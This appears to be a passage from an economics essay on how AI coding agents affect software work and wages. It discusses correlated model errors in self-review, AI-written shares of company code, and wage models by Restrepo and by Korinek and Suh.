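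Indirect evidence suggests that errors repeat. If Claude Opus 4.8 had been equally likely to succeed on every SWE-Nexus task and each attempt had been independent, it would have solved 85 per cent of tasks at least once in four attempts. It actually solved 45 per cent, so it mostly failed at the same tasks again.

This means another attempt by the same model is a poor safeguard, but it doesn't give a value for $s$. Some tasks are hard, and recognising a wrong answer can be easier than producing a right one. A reviewer that runs new tests also has information the author lacked. To estimate $s$, researchers would need to plant or find defects in code by several models and have each model review both its own code and the others'. Without this estimate, a forecaster can't tell how many human reviews agents could safely replace.

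### Agents that help build their successors

Coding agents write much of the software AI companies use, including the software for building new models. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, according to WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Says Claude Now Writes 80% of Its Production Code* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the share was in the low single digits when Claude Code launched in February 2025. At Google, AI generated 75 per cent of new code by April, up from 50 per cent the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*. The same article cites a survey of 1,149 technology professionals, who estimated that AI generated or significantly assisted 42 per cent of the code they contributed in 2025.

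Some engineers at these companies have stopped writing code. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said in January that he hadn't written any for more than two months (Nolan 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*). But engineers at Anthropic still choose the work, review the changes and decide what to merge, and Google's engineers approve the generated code. In September, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). That is far below the share of Anthropic's code that Claude writes, though what counts as leading is a matter of judgement.

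Anthropic's engineers shipped about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but The Decoder notes that the real productivity gain is unclear. In the one-layer formula for code and human effort, with equal weights, eight times the code raises output by 26 per cent if the elasticity of substitution is 0.25 and by 183 per cent if it is 1. Review was the bottleneck at the firms that Chen and Stratton studied, and AI research also needs computing power for experiments.

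The cost rule takes the machine's productivity at each task as given. This was a fair simplification for a robot that welds car doors, because welding more doors doesn't improve the robot. But when agents do part of the research behind the next model, today's automation affects how soon agents will be able to do other tasks. The extreme case is what researchers call recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system would design and develop its successor by itself. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes this as neither achieved nor inevitable. Even if agents do much less of the research than that, a forecaster who extrapolates from years when people did most of it may underestimate the pace of progress, unless some other part of the research becomes the bottleneck.

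### Comparative advantage under scarce computing power

Even if models eventually do every software task better than people, developers might still have work, because computing power is limited and whatever is used for review can't also be used to write features. Under comparative advantage, people would then do the tasks where their disadvantage relative to AI is smallest. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin discuss a version of this argument in which powerful AI is to people as people are to ants, and trade between them could still be useful.

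Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out how far the argument goes. The chapter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the knowledge of how to do all economically valuable work with computing power, or compute. The amount of any kind of work that gets done is

$$X = L + \frac{Q}{a}$$

where $L$ is human labour, $Q$ is the compute spent on that work and $a$ is the compute needed to replace one unit of labour. AGI means that $a$ is finite for every kind of work. It may still be so large that using a person is cheaper.

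Suppose an hour of compute can produce 20 features or 4 reviews, while an hour of a developer's time produces one of either. Every feature needs a review, and developers have 10 hours in total. AI is better at both tasks, but its advantage is smaller in review.

| Hours of compute | Finished features | Share of reviews by developers | Pay per developer hour, in finished features | Developers' share of income |
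|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 100% | 0.50 | 100% |
| 1 | 11.7 | 86% | 0.83 | 71% |
| 10 | 41.7 | 24% | 0.83 | 20% |
| 100 | 341.7 | 3% | 0.83 | 2% |

Comparative advantage correctly implies that the developers will spend all their time on review, but AI will do some of the reviewing too. If developers did all the reviewing, output could never exceed 10 features, so any extra compute has to go into both tasks. A developer's hour is then worth the quarter of an hour of compute it saves, however much output grows.

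Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, without which the economy can't keep growing, from supplementary work ("accessory" in the July draft). As compute becomes abundant, AI takes on all bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it. Some supplementary work may remain entirely human, possibly including hospitality, the arts and design. Wages for this work can't rise above the cost of the compute that would replace the worker. Labour's share of income falls towards zero, but total wages end up at least as high as before AGI if labour and compute are the only scarce resources.

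How wages change over time matters to developers at least as much as where they end up. If compute is the constraint, firms automate gradually and wages change smoothly, but if model capability is the constraint, firms automate each task as soon as a model can do it, and wages can drop suddenly. The drop is certain when AI learns the last task for which a skill was scarce. Coding currently looks closer to the second case, because at the token price assumed earlier, compute is a smaller obstacle than the agent's success rate and the time spent checking its work.

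Restrepo also considers research done by AI. If ideas become harder to find at a rate $\beta$, output grows $1 + 1/\beta$ times as fast as compute. For example, if $\beta$ is 2 and compute grows by 20 per cent a year, output grows by 30 per cent a year. AI research therefore speeds up growth in this model, but it leads to explosive growth only if the supply of compute grows explosively.

### Automation and the supply of capital

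Earlier task models describe a race between automation and the creation of new tasks. Korinek and Suh treat new tasks as recombinations of old ones, so the race in their model is between automation and the accumulation of capital, such as computers and machines. Machines can do every atomistic task below a certain complexity, and that limit rises over time. Workers who lose tasks move into the remaining ones, which makes labor less scarce there. But more capital makes the automated tasks more plentiful, which raises the value of the tasks people still do.

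Let $f$ be the share of tasks that machines can do, and measure capital $K$ and labour $L$ in units that produce the same amount of an automated task. Labour earns more than capital only as long as

$$f < \frac{K}{K+L}$$

If there is three times as much capital as labour, wages fall to the return on capital once machines can do 75 per cent of tasks, even though people must still do the other 25 per cent. If capital grows to nine times labour, the threshold rises to 90 per cent. Having some tasks that only people can do is therefore not enough to protect wages if automation outpaces investment.

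The long-run result depends on whether human work has a maximum complexity. If it does, machines eventually do everything and wages collapse, however much people save and invest. If there is no maximum and enough very complex work remains, wages can rise forever. Korinek and Suh also state this condition as a requirement that automation proceed slowly enough. In one of their simulations, a burst of automation, for example in office work, is followed by slow progress on the remaining work. Wages collapse at first and recover once capital has caught up.

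This seems to contradict Restrepo's finding that total wages end up higher. The results differ partly because the comparisons start from different points. Restrepo compares the final state with an economy that has no compute, where people have only their own labour. Korinek and Suh start with workers who already benefit from being scarce relative to capital, and full automation removes that benefit. Neither model predicts developers' pay, because developers who lose tasks can move into other work.

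### New parameters or a new framework

Restrepo builds on task models, as do Korinek and Suh, which is a good argument for keeping the framework. A forecaster can assign the machine some productivity at every task, include compute and human checking in its cost, and count only the new tasks that go to people. Demirer and colleagues add some support. Their model departs from the standard framework, but they show that, under additional assumptions, an economy of firms that use chains has the same general kind of production function.

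The argument for replacing the task-based framework is that some of its parameters have no fixed value. The cost rule requires an estimate of how productive an agent is at reviewing code, but that productivity depends on whether the same model wrote the code. The value of automating the review also depends on which neighbouring steps the agent does. Demirer and colleagues object that standard models treat tasks as predetermined and independent. In their model, the firm chooses where one task ends and the next begins.

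Their model isn't a complete replacement, however. It gives AI a single level of quality, assumes that failures are independent, and keeps the set of steps fixed, so it leaves out uneven ability, shared errors and new tasks. A more modest change is to keep the cost comparison but apply it to entire workflows. For example, a team could compare the cost of a bug fix that an agent writes and a person reviews with the cost of one that two different models handle, including the expected cost of defects in each. The team wouldn't have to give "review" a single score that applies to both workflows.
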